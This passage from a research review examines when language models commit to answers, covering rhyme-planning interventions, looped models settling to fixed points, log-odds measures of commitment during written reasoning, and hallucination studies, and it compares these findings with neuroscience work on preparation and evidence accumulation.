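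To test backward planning, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines did about as well as ordinary ones.

The two tests may disagree because they differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme during their test, and strong steering could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed the rhyme entirely, so a few helpful words at the end of the line might be enough to affect the result. Both results are consistent with planning over short distances. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such planning in Qwen3 14B, where a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night".

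The location of an edit also affects what it can show. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but that word is the evidence that determines the rhyme, so altering its representation is like altering the dots that a monkey watches. The change in the rhyme shows that the model uses the evidence but reveals little about when. Steering at the line break is more informative, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

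### Which token holds the plan

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two locations in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, linear probes could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the states at one token with states from a prompt whose first line ended in a different sound. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's first line when they replaced the token's state at every layer.

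| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In the other models, that information was readable there but had almost no effect, and later tokens seem to get the rhyme from the rhyme word itself. The line break may contain the information only because it attends to the word before it.

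When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B, the effect at the rhyme word dropped sharply around layer 30. The effect at the line break rose at the same depth and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 accounted for about 90% of that peak. The size of the peak is uncertain (95% interval 48% to 78%) because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. However, a separate test with steering vectors showed the same shift.

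After layer 30, changing the evidence at the rhyme word no longer changes the rhyme, because the information has moved to the line break. The replacement there still changes the rhyme, so the drop at the rhyme word doesn't show that the model has committed to one.

Any method that follows a single depth-wise trajectory can make a plan appear to form later than it did. Suppose a 40-layer model represents "rabbit" at the line break by layer 20, and a head in layer 30 copies it to the token "starving", where the model has to produce the next word. At "starving", the first 29 layers may contain no trace of the plan. The logit lens shows "rabbit" from layer 30 onward, so the settling layer is 30. A researcher who records only this position would conclude that the model chose the word at layer 30, just before writing it, although the plan had formed six tokens earlier.

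A better decoder can find a plan in an output-null direction because the plan is present in the recorded state, but no decoder can find a plan that is still at another token. Maar and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2 9B, where two heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line but usually affected the next word only towards the end of the second line. In four examples, replacing these heads' output reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering.

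Researchers therefore need to record the model's states at every token position. They probably need to train a separate probe for each position, because a probe that works at the line break may fail at "starving", just as decoders trained on movement preparation can fail during movement. They also have to edit the states they decode, or they would mistake the rhymes that probes can read in Qwen3 and Llama for plans.

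### An edit that works only at the last token

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) argues that transformers commit early. In what the paper calls "prolepsis", a decision forms in early layers, attention heads sustain it, and no later layer corrects it. The evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The July 2026 revision withdrew or weakened several claims from the first version, released in April.

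Jacopin first tried to redirect Gemma's rhymes with six methods that act on the residual stream, including steering vectors and replacement of the whole state. None made the target word the top prediction. Editing CLT features worked better. In a poem whose third line ended in "about", Jacopin suppressed the features for that sound and injected one for "around". At the final token of the prompt, this edit raised the probability of "around" to 46%, but at every other token the probability stayed near 5 in 100 million.

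The comparison between the feature edits and the six failed methods is uneven. Jacopin used the six methods without suppressing the natural rhyme and counted them as successful only if the target became the most likely word. The feature edits included suppression, and any rise in the target's probability counted as success. The revision therefore limits the conclusion to the methods tested and cites the successful steering by Maar and colleagues.

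The first version presented the sharp peak as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. The revision reports that the line break has no causal effect in either model, and that the effective site is the final prompt token, immediately before the word the model must predict. The result is therefore not evidence of a plan made several words ahead.

The peak might even appear in a model with no plan. Jacopin selected features whose output vectors resembled particular words, and injected "around" in the last four of Gemma's 26 layers. Such an edit can raise the word's score almost directly at the final token, whereas the effect of an edit at an earlier token would have to travel through attention in the few remaining layers. Most edits were also weak. Of 136 combinations of prompt and injected word, 95 had their largest effect at the final token, but only nine raised the word's probability to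 10% or more.

Jacopin identifies attention heads that route the decision, mainly head 5 in layer 21 of Gemma. On the one prompt measured with the main set of features, the edit reduced this head's attention to the planning site from 0.316 to 0.270. In Llama, a different head changed most for each rhyme. These figures measure where the heads attended, not how much their output contributed to the rhyme. Ma and Rui, and Maar and colleagues, have better evidence of that contribution because they replaced the heads' outputs and measured the effect on the text.

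The paper also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. In the 16-layer Llama, rhyme words appeared in the middle layers and then faded, while in Gemma they persisted to the end. Jacopin now calls this a hypothesis, and little data supports it. Gemma produced no rhymes in ten couplets when layers 22 to 25 were skipped, but the intact model had produced only two in ten, so the difference could easily be chance. The two models also differ in training data and design, so depth may not explain the contrast between them. Depth alone is clearly not enough to produce a plan at the line break, since the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B has none that it uses.

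### When small edits to a fact disappear

Jacopin's experiments on factual recall more closely resemble the attractor tests in mice. Adding the difference between the states for two countries changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin", which reached a probability of 39%. Edits smaller than about 1.2 times that difference mostly disappeared within one or two layers, with 81% absorbed in Llama and 92% in Gemma. Edits to rhymes had no such threshold, and their effect on attention grew in proportion to their strength until it levelled off.

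If each answer had its own basin, we would expect a threshold, but not one above 1.0, because a push of 1.0 times the difference should already turn the state for one country into the state for the other. If it takes 1.2, something outside the edited state may be restoring the first answer, most likely attention to the country's name elsewhere in the prompt. In the mouse cortex, input from other areas could produce the same kind of recovery. Testing random pushes of the same length would show whether the model recovers from any small disturbance or only from those that point towards a rival answer.

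In another test, Jacopin replaced the states at the words that name a fact's subject in 89 pairs of prompts for Llama. Replacing them in the first four layers changed 22.5% of predictions, in layers 8 to 11 it changed 17.6%, and in the last four layers it changed none of 596. Jacopin concludes that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12. But the information about the subject may already have moved to the last position by then. Changing the state at that position could still change the prediction, as changing the state at the line break did in Gemma 3 27B after the rhyme word had lost its effect.

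### Readiness and commitment

A monkey can prepare a reach without committing to it, and can switch to another if a barrier blocks the target. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* reports that the preparatory pattern of neural activity also appears before almost automatic reaches, by only a few tens of milliseconds, and resembles the pattern for the same reach after a long delay. This pattern seems to set the starting point for the movement, whether or not the animal has deliberated. A preparatory state therefore shows which movement the animal would make if it moved now.

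The evidence from rhymes supports a similar reading. Some models store a candidate word or sound before using it, and researchers can still replace it during that time. Edits at other tokens fail in Claude, possibly because the later computation does not read the injected feature from those tokens, so these failures do not show that the choice is final.

Jacopin tried to test directly whether the choice was irrevocable. With the edit that produced "around" in place, Jacopin injected a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose from 46% to 51%, and "back" stayed near zero. The main routing head's attention did not change either, but it could not have, because that head is in layer 21, before the layers where "back" was injected. The experiment also kept injecting "around" through those same layers, so it tested whether one artificial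 signal could overcome another, not whether the model's own choice could be reversed.

A better test would start with a rhyme the model chose itself and allow that choice to change. Researchers would first find contrary evidence that reliably changes the rhyme when introduced early, such as the model's hidden state at a line break in another poem. They would then introduce the same evidence at later layers, or after the model had written part of the second line, and score the finished couplets.

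As with the evidence cutoff, researchers would also have to compare weak and strong preferences, since a replacement could fail because the model had stopped reading from that token. Suppose a replacement at layer 35 changes 70% of the rhymes in poems where the model had no strong preference among several words, but only 5% in poems where it strongly favoured one. The first result would show that the model can still read from the token at that layer, so the replacement's failure in the second group would suggest commitment.

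## Commitment across generated tokens and repeated loops

New words can be added between generated tokens, and many looped models receive their prompt again on every loop, so researchers can introduce late evidence without editing a model's states. Token generation and looping are also recurrent and use the same weights at every step, so some concepts from neuroscience fit them better than they fit computation across layers. Researchers have found states that settle and answers that stop changing, but they have rarely tested whether new evidence could still change them.

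### One map, applied many times

A looped model applies the same block of layers, R, on every loop:

h(t+1) = R(h(t), e)

Here h(t) is the state after t loops and e is a representation of the prompt. Feeding e in again on every loop is called input injection. A fixed point is a state h* for which R(h*, e) = h*. Because R is the same on every loop, a model that reaches h* stays there.

Text generation also applies the same function repeatedly, but its state includes all the text so far. That text grows with every token, so the state can't return to an earlier one. Researchers instead look for the point after which the preferred final answer stays the same.

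### Looped models that settle and one that drifts

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 maths word problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its value on the last loop. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model retrofitted with a loop came close to that value within a few loops and stayed close. Ouro 1.4B kept drifting. The distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so the evidence for a fixed point is how early the state gets close to its final value.

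Each layer in the block has its own fixed point, so the retrofitted Llama's state returns to the same position at a given layer on every loop. The apparent rotation in a plot comes only from the state moving through these positions in layer order.

Only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens had states that circled or slid steadily instead of settling, and a long system prompt raised this to 0.14%. Both figures depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye.

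Whether a model settles depends heavily on its architecture. In networks with random weights, input injection produced fixed points under most normalisation schemes, though not under Ouro's, and no network settled without injection. Blayney and colleagues explain part of this with a linear approximation in which a matrix A multiplies the state at each loop. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so differences between states don't shrink. In three retrofitted models with injection, the largest eigenvalue of A had a magnitude of 0.45 to 0.52, so in this approximation those differences eventually shrink by about half per loop.

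To test the effect of stability, they trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops, differing mainly in a single number that replaced A. When the number was 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. When it was 0.25, the state and predictions remained stable up to 128 loops. A fixed point therefore makes the output less sensitive to when the computation stops. But settling alone is not evidence of a decision, because networks with random weights can also settle, even though they haven't learned any options to choose between.

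### Settled states can still follow new evidence

A simple example shows the difference between settling and commitment. Suppose two systems start at 0 and receive evidence e, which is +1 for six loops and −1 afterwards. The first follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5e. The second follows the two-attractor rule used above with a weak input, x(t+1) = 1.4x(t) − 0.4x(t)³ + 0.1e.

| Loop | Evidence used | One fixed point | Two attractors |
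|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 6 | +1 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 7 | −1 | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| 8 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.88 | 0.85 |

By loop 6 both systems have nearly settled. When the evidence reverses, the first system follows it to −1, while the second stays near +0.84 however long the contrary evidence lasts, so only the second has committed in the strict sense. The first has a single fixed point for each value of e, so it would recover from any push, but it keeps responding to evidence.

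The size of A does not show which of the two a trained model resembles, because the linear approximation leaves out the nonlinear part that could create a second attractor. Researchers could start a model from different states on the same prompt and check whether it settles on different answers. This is easy with Huginn, which already starts from random numbers. Researchers could also replace the injected prompt with a contradictory one after the state has settled.

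In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens becomes less accurate in the early layers of the block and recovers towards the end, because the early layers move the state out of the form that the output step reads. A settling rule applied to every layer in turn could therefore wrongly count the answer as lost on each of these loops. Comparing the same layer across loops avoids this.

### Models trained to reach a fixed point

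In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) train Attractor Models to settle on an output vector. An ordinary transformer, called the backbone, makes a first guess at the vector. A second, usually smaller network then refines the guess until it nearly stops changing, up to a maximum number of steps. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction, applied to the refined vector.

In models with 60 million parameters, 99.7% of tokens converged when the first guess was added back at every step, compared with 12.4% when it was used only as the starting point. This agrees with the finding that input injection helps looped models settle.

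During training, the backbone's first guess moved close to the fixed point. In models with 140 to 770 million parameters, skipping the refinement reduced accuracy only slightly. The backbone therefore does most of the computation needed for the answer before the loop begins. Because it is a stack of different layers, it poses the same difficulties for attractor methods as any other such stack. Convergence from one good guess also doesn't show that rival answers have separate basins, despite the models' name.

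### Log-odds between two possible endings

For written responses, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment through the probabilities of two possible final lines, such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". At each token they calculate

δ(t) = log P("yes" line | text so far) − log P("no" line | text so far)

The measure needs no trained decoder, because the probability of a line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model commits at the first token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 88%) and after which δ does not change sign before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from that point to the verdict.

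For example, δ might take these values in a response that ends in "yes" at token 43:

| Token | 1 | 10 | 20 | 26 | 33 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | +2.6 | −1.1 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +6.0 |

If δ keeps its sign between the tokens shown, commitment comes at token 26 and the lead is 17. Token 1 doesn't count because δ later turns negative. The dip to +1.6 doesn't cancel the commitment, because only a change of sign would.

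Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to write two partial sums, the total, the parity and then the verdict. They also had it compare two sums in another task, and ran a version of the experiment with tighter control of the output format.

| Task | Mean position of the verdict | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
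| Parity, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Parity, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The parity leads probably make commitment look earlier than it was. Just before the verdict, the model writes "parity = even" or "parity = odd", which already gives the answer. In the stricter version, the leads are about as long as the text between the word "even" and the verdict, so much of each lead may come after the model has in effect answered.

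A default preference may also have lengthened the average lead. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stops once δ exceeds 2 in either direction and its last three available signs agree. In the parity tasks, the rule stopped almost immediately and predicted the eventual answer correctly only 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. So the model often had a strong preference before it had calculated anything. When the eventual answer happens to match this default and δ never changes sign, the definition places commitment at the start. This may be why the mean leads for parity are 17 to 20 tokens but the medians are only 9 or 10.

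The same result shows that δ can pass 2 and still reverse, so a threshold on δ does not act like the bound in the drift-diffusion model, where D stops once it reaches the bound. In the standard parity task, δ changed sign 4.3 times per response on average.

The comparison task gives better evidence of an early preference. In that task, δ settled after about five tokens on average, and the stopping rule predicted 95% of the eventual answers. A rough estimate is often enough to guess which of two sums is larger, but it doesn't help with parity. In eight wrong responses, the preference settled on the mistaken answer an average of 18.6 tokens before the verdict.

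### Why a greedy rollout can't test commitment

With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, stopping a response partway and letting the model finish it always gives the same answer. The model continues from the same text, so it picks the same next token, and so on through to the verdict. If this were used to test when the model commits to an answer, it would date every commitment to the prompt.

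The log-odds avoid this problem because they include the probability of the answer that the model never writes. Researchers could also sample many continuations at random, but this would measure how predictable the final answer is, not how probable the model makes each answer at the current point. Halfway through an easy calculation, the model might give the two answers about equal probability, so that δ is close to zero, although 99% of the continuations would end in "yes".

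### Reading and steering the preference

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a linear readout could recover δ from the state at layer 21. Within one prompt format, its predictions correlated with δ at 0.93 to 0.96. Training on three formats together worked almost as well. When they trained it on two formats and tested it on the third, the correlation fell to 0.77 for the standard prompt, 0.73 for the changed answer words and 0.44 for the reworded prompt.

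The information is therefore present in each format, but its direction in state space changes with the prompt. A simple correction for shifts in average and scale did not solve this. A commitment detector trained on one kind of prompt may fail on another, much as a decoder trained during movement preparation may fail during the movement.

Steering along such a direction at layer 24 moved δ the intended way in 68% of states at the highest strength tested. But the average change was only 0.115, while δ was on average about 2.58 from zero. The favoured answer changed in 1.6% of states, and in a small test none of the final written answers changed. These pushes were too weak to show whether the answer could still change. The experiment also didn't compare pushes before and after the estimated moment of commitment, which would have been closer to the test with late clicks.

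### Late commitment in written addition

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) finds that answers stabilize near the end of written reasoning. Dalton uses three successive versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct from different stages of post-training. All three versions solved 45 additions of four-digit numbers and 32 of six-digit numbers step by step.

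Dalton cut each solution off after every reasoning step, added a cue for the final answer, and recorded what each version of the model wrote. A model counts as committed at a cut if its answer is correct there and at every later cut. Across all pairings of the version that wrote the reasoning with the version that continued it, at most 18.8% of solutions met this condition halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44.4% did 80% of the way through. At the end, the share ranged from 40.0% to 84.4%.

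Many answers were correct before any reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply once the reasoning began and recovered near the end. Interrupting a half-finished calculation can make a model output a partial result, so Dalton does not interpret the fall as the loss of a known answer.

The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is smaller when both results are expressed as shares of the response. In their stricter parity tests, commitment came about 92% of the way to the verdict, which is also late. The remaining difference could come from the definition of commitment, the model or the task.

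Dalton's definition counts only correct answers, so a model that settles on a wrong sum never counts as committed. That lowers the percentages but doesn't explain why commitment comes late, because even in solutions that ended in the correct answer, forced answers were often wrong partway through. The requirement that every later answer be correct matters more. If a model gave the right answer 95% of the time at each of ten remaining cuts, and errors were independent, it would be right at all ten about 60% of the time.

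The models differ too, and nobody has applied both definitions to the same model. But Zhang and colleagues also found positive leads in Qwen2.5 and GLM-4, and Dalton found late commitment in all three versions of Olmo, so neither result is limited to one model.

The task probably explains most of the difference. A model can favour "yes" or "no" at any moment, even without a reason, whereas a sum is correct only if every digit is. A model that works out the sum in writing produces the digits one after another, so it cannot give the full answer halfway through. The task also mattered when the model and the definition stayed the same. In the stricter tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B committed about 68% of the way through when it compared sums, against 92% for parity.

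### Actions that settle halfway through the reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Dalton co-authored, used a similar forced-answer method and found earlier commitment. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose among the four directions. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred direction no longer changed.

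The model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was nearly the same when Okcu and colleagues used only the text before the model first mentioned a move as a decision, so the model was not just repeating what it had written. Of the 753 decisions in which the model also stated its choice explicitly, nearly all settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

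This is stronger evidence than the parity leads were that an answer can settle well before the text reveals it. Dalton also cites two other 2026 papers, *Reasoning Theater* and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, as evidence that models often need little of their written reasoning to reach the final answer, but need more of it on difficult problems. That difference between easier and harder problems would fit both the early commitment in the grid and the late commitment in long additions.

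The last change of preference may not mark the moment of a decision, though. Even a random walk that drifts towards neither of two options and has no bound must change sign for the last time somewhere, and over many long walks the median position of that change is halfway. With four options it would tend to come later, so the 49% figure doesn't mean that the agent behaved like a random walk. But researchers should compare settling times with such a baseline before they treat them as evidence of commitment. In the grid, the preferred direction changed an average of six times per decision before it settled, and the changes gradually became less frequent, so Okcu and colleagues describe a gradual process without a sharp transition.

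The agent's choices became firmer during its reasoning, but its states did not carry more precise information about its situation. The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position and other facts from those states, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They used both to calculate the belief-action gap, the value the chosen move gives up compared with the best move, given what the probes read. The gap fell from 0.467 before the reasoning to 0.268 after it, while the probes' accuracy at reading position from states they had not been trained on fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

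In the drift-diffusion model, one variable holds both the evidence and the preference, but in the agent, the preference became clearer while the position became harder to read. Information about the position may still have been available at other tokens, because the probes read only the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three tokens of the reasoning.

### How models weigh evidence over time

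The experiments so far show when an answer settles but not how much each piece of evidence contributed to it. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) measured these contributions with a task much like the rats' clicks. Seven models received one letter per turn and had to say which of two letters had appeared more often. In the main experiment, the models had to wait until the last letter and then answer either directly or after written reasoning. A regression estimated how strongly a letter at each position affected the answer.

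A perfect counter gives every letter the same weight. An accumulator with a bound gives early letters more weight on average, because it ignores letters that arrive after it reaches the bound. In the models that answered directly, the last letters counted most, the first had a small effect, and those in between had little. Their accuracy was generally close to chance. This pattern gives no sign that the models committed to an answer while they were reading.

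With written reasoning, the weights became nearly equal. In the examples Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down running counts, which they then used in their final answers. This suggests that the models did the counting during the reasoning and had not simply stored the count beforehand. If so, the answer could settle only after much of the counting was done, as in Dalton's additions.

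Reasoning length is the closest measure here to a reaction time. Unlike the decision time of a drift-diffusion model, it depended far more on the number of letters than on how clearly one letter outnumbered the other.

In a separate experiment, models played ten games in one conversation, without written reasoning, and were told after each decision whether it was correct. They became more confident, but their answers got worse and depended even more on the last letters. A large margin between two answers can therefore reflect confidence without showing that the model has weighed the evidence well.

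### When wrong answers seem harder to leave

The strongest claim about attractors during generation concerns false statements, or hallucinations. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were false. For example, when asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon". Random sampling thus produces different outcomes from an identical starting state, which a single forward pass does not.

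Akarlar then copied the state at one layer from a false continuation into a correct one, just after the first generated token, and also did the reverse, with 24 trials per layer in each direction. At the most effective layer, copying in the false continuation's state made the correct one false in 87.5% of trials. Copying a correct continuation's state into a false one corrected it in only 33.3% of trials at the most effective layer for that direction. The averages over all layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that false answers lie in a deep basin of attraction, which is easy to enter and hard to leave.

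But the asymmetry could simply reflect how often the model is wrong on these prompts. When Akarlar sampled new answers without any intervention, only 10.4% were correct. If copying a state mainly disrupts the model and returns it to its usual behaviour, correct answers will often become false and false ones will seldom become correct, even without an attractor. The controls with states from other prompts or other false answers covered only attempts to correct an answer. The missing control would copy a state from an unrelated prompt, or from another correct answer, into a correct continuation and measure how often it becomes false.

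The measurements are also noisy. Akarlar tested corrections at layer 20, just after the first token, in three series of 24 trials, and the success rates were 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%. That range covers most of the rise from 12.5% to 33.3% when the intervention continued for four tokens, which Akarlar considers a sign of a deep basin. The 87.5% success rate for corruption is the highest of 28 layers, and in the other two series the rate at the same layer and token was about 58% to 67%.

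The correct and false continuations diverged as soon as their first tokens differed, which Akarlar describes as immediate commitment. But from then on the model was continuing different texts. Once it has generated "Yangon", a fluent continuation will usually be about Yangon. As with refusals, the text generated so far can keep the model on one choice even if there is no attractor in its states.

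The state at the end of the prompt also predicted how often the model would hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.78 across prompts. The correlation was not significant within single categories, such as questions with false premises, so the probe seems mostly to detect kinds of prompt that lead to errors. It could not predict which answer a particular sample would contain, because all samples from one prompt start from the same state.

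### Late evidence in generated text

Two experiments come closer to testing whether new evidence can still change a decision, because they changed the text that a model had to continue. Dalton found ten addition problems that the earliest and final versions of Olmo both solved correctly without reasoning, but that the earliest version got wrong when it wrote out its reasoning. When given this complete reasoning, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version on seven. So the models were not committed to the correct answer, even though it was available at the start. However, they may just have copied the wrong total from the text. Okcu and colleagues similarly found that forced moves followed reasoning transplanted from another decision, while edits to the model's internal states had limited influence.

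Neither result shows whether evidence loses its effect once an answer has settled. Thornhill's null result for generated tokens doesn't answer this either, because the measurement was too imprecise. To repeat the late-click test, researchers would have to introduce evidence before and after the estimated point of commitment and compare its effects.

Applying Zhang and colleagues' definition of commitment to the altered response would make this test circular. A response whose answer changes after token 26 cannot, by definition, have been committed at token 26, so evidence after commitment would always seem to have no effect. With greedy decoding, researchers could avoid this problem by first letting the model finish undisturbed and finding its commitment time. They could then reproduce the same response up to a chosen token, insert a correction such as "the third number is 7, not 8", and let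 the model continue. Researchers cannot replay a rat's trial with different clicks in this way.

Suppose inserting a correction ten tokens before the commitment time changed 80% of the answers, and inserting an equally clear one ten tokens after it changed 10%. The model would have mostly stopped responding to evidence at about the time its preference settled. If both corrections changed 80%, the preference would have been stable only because the model had seen no evidence against it.
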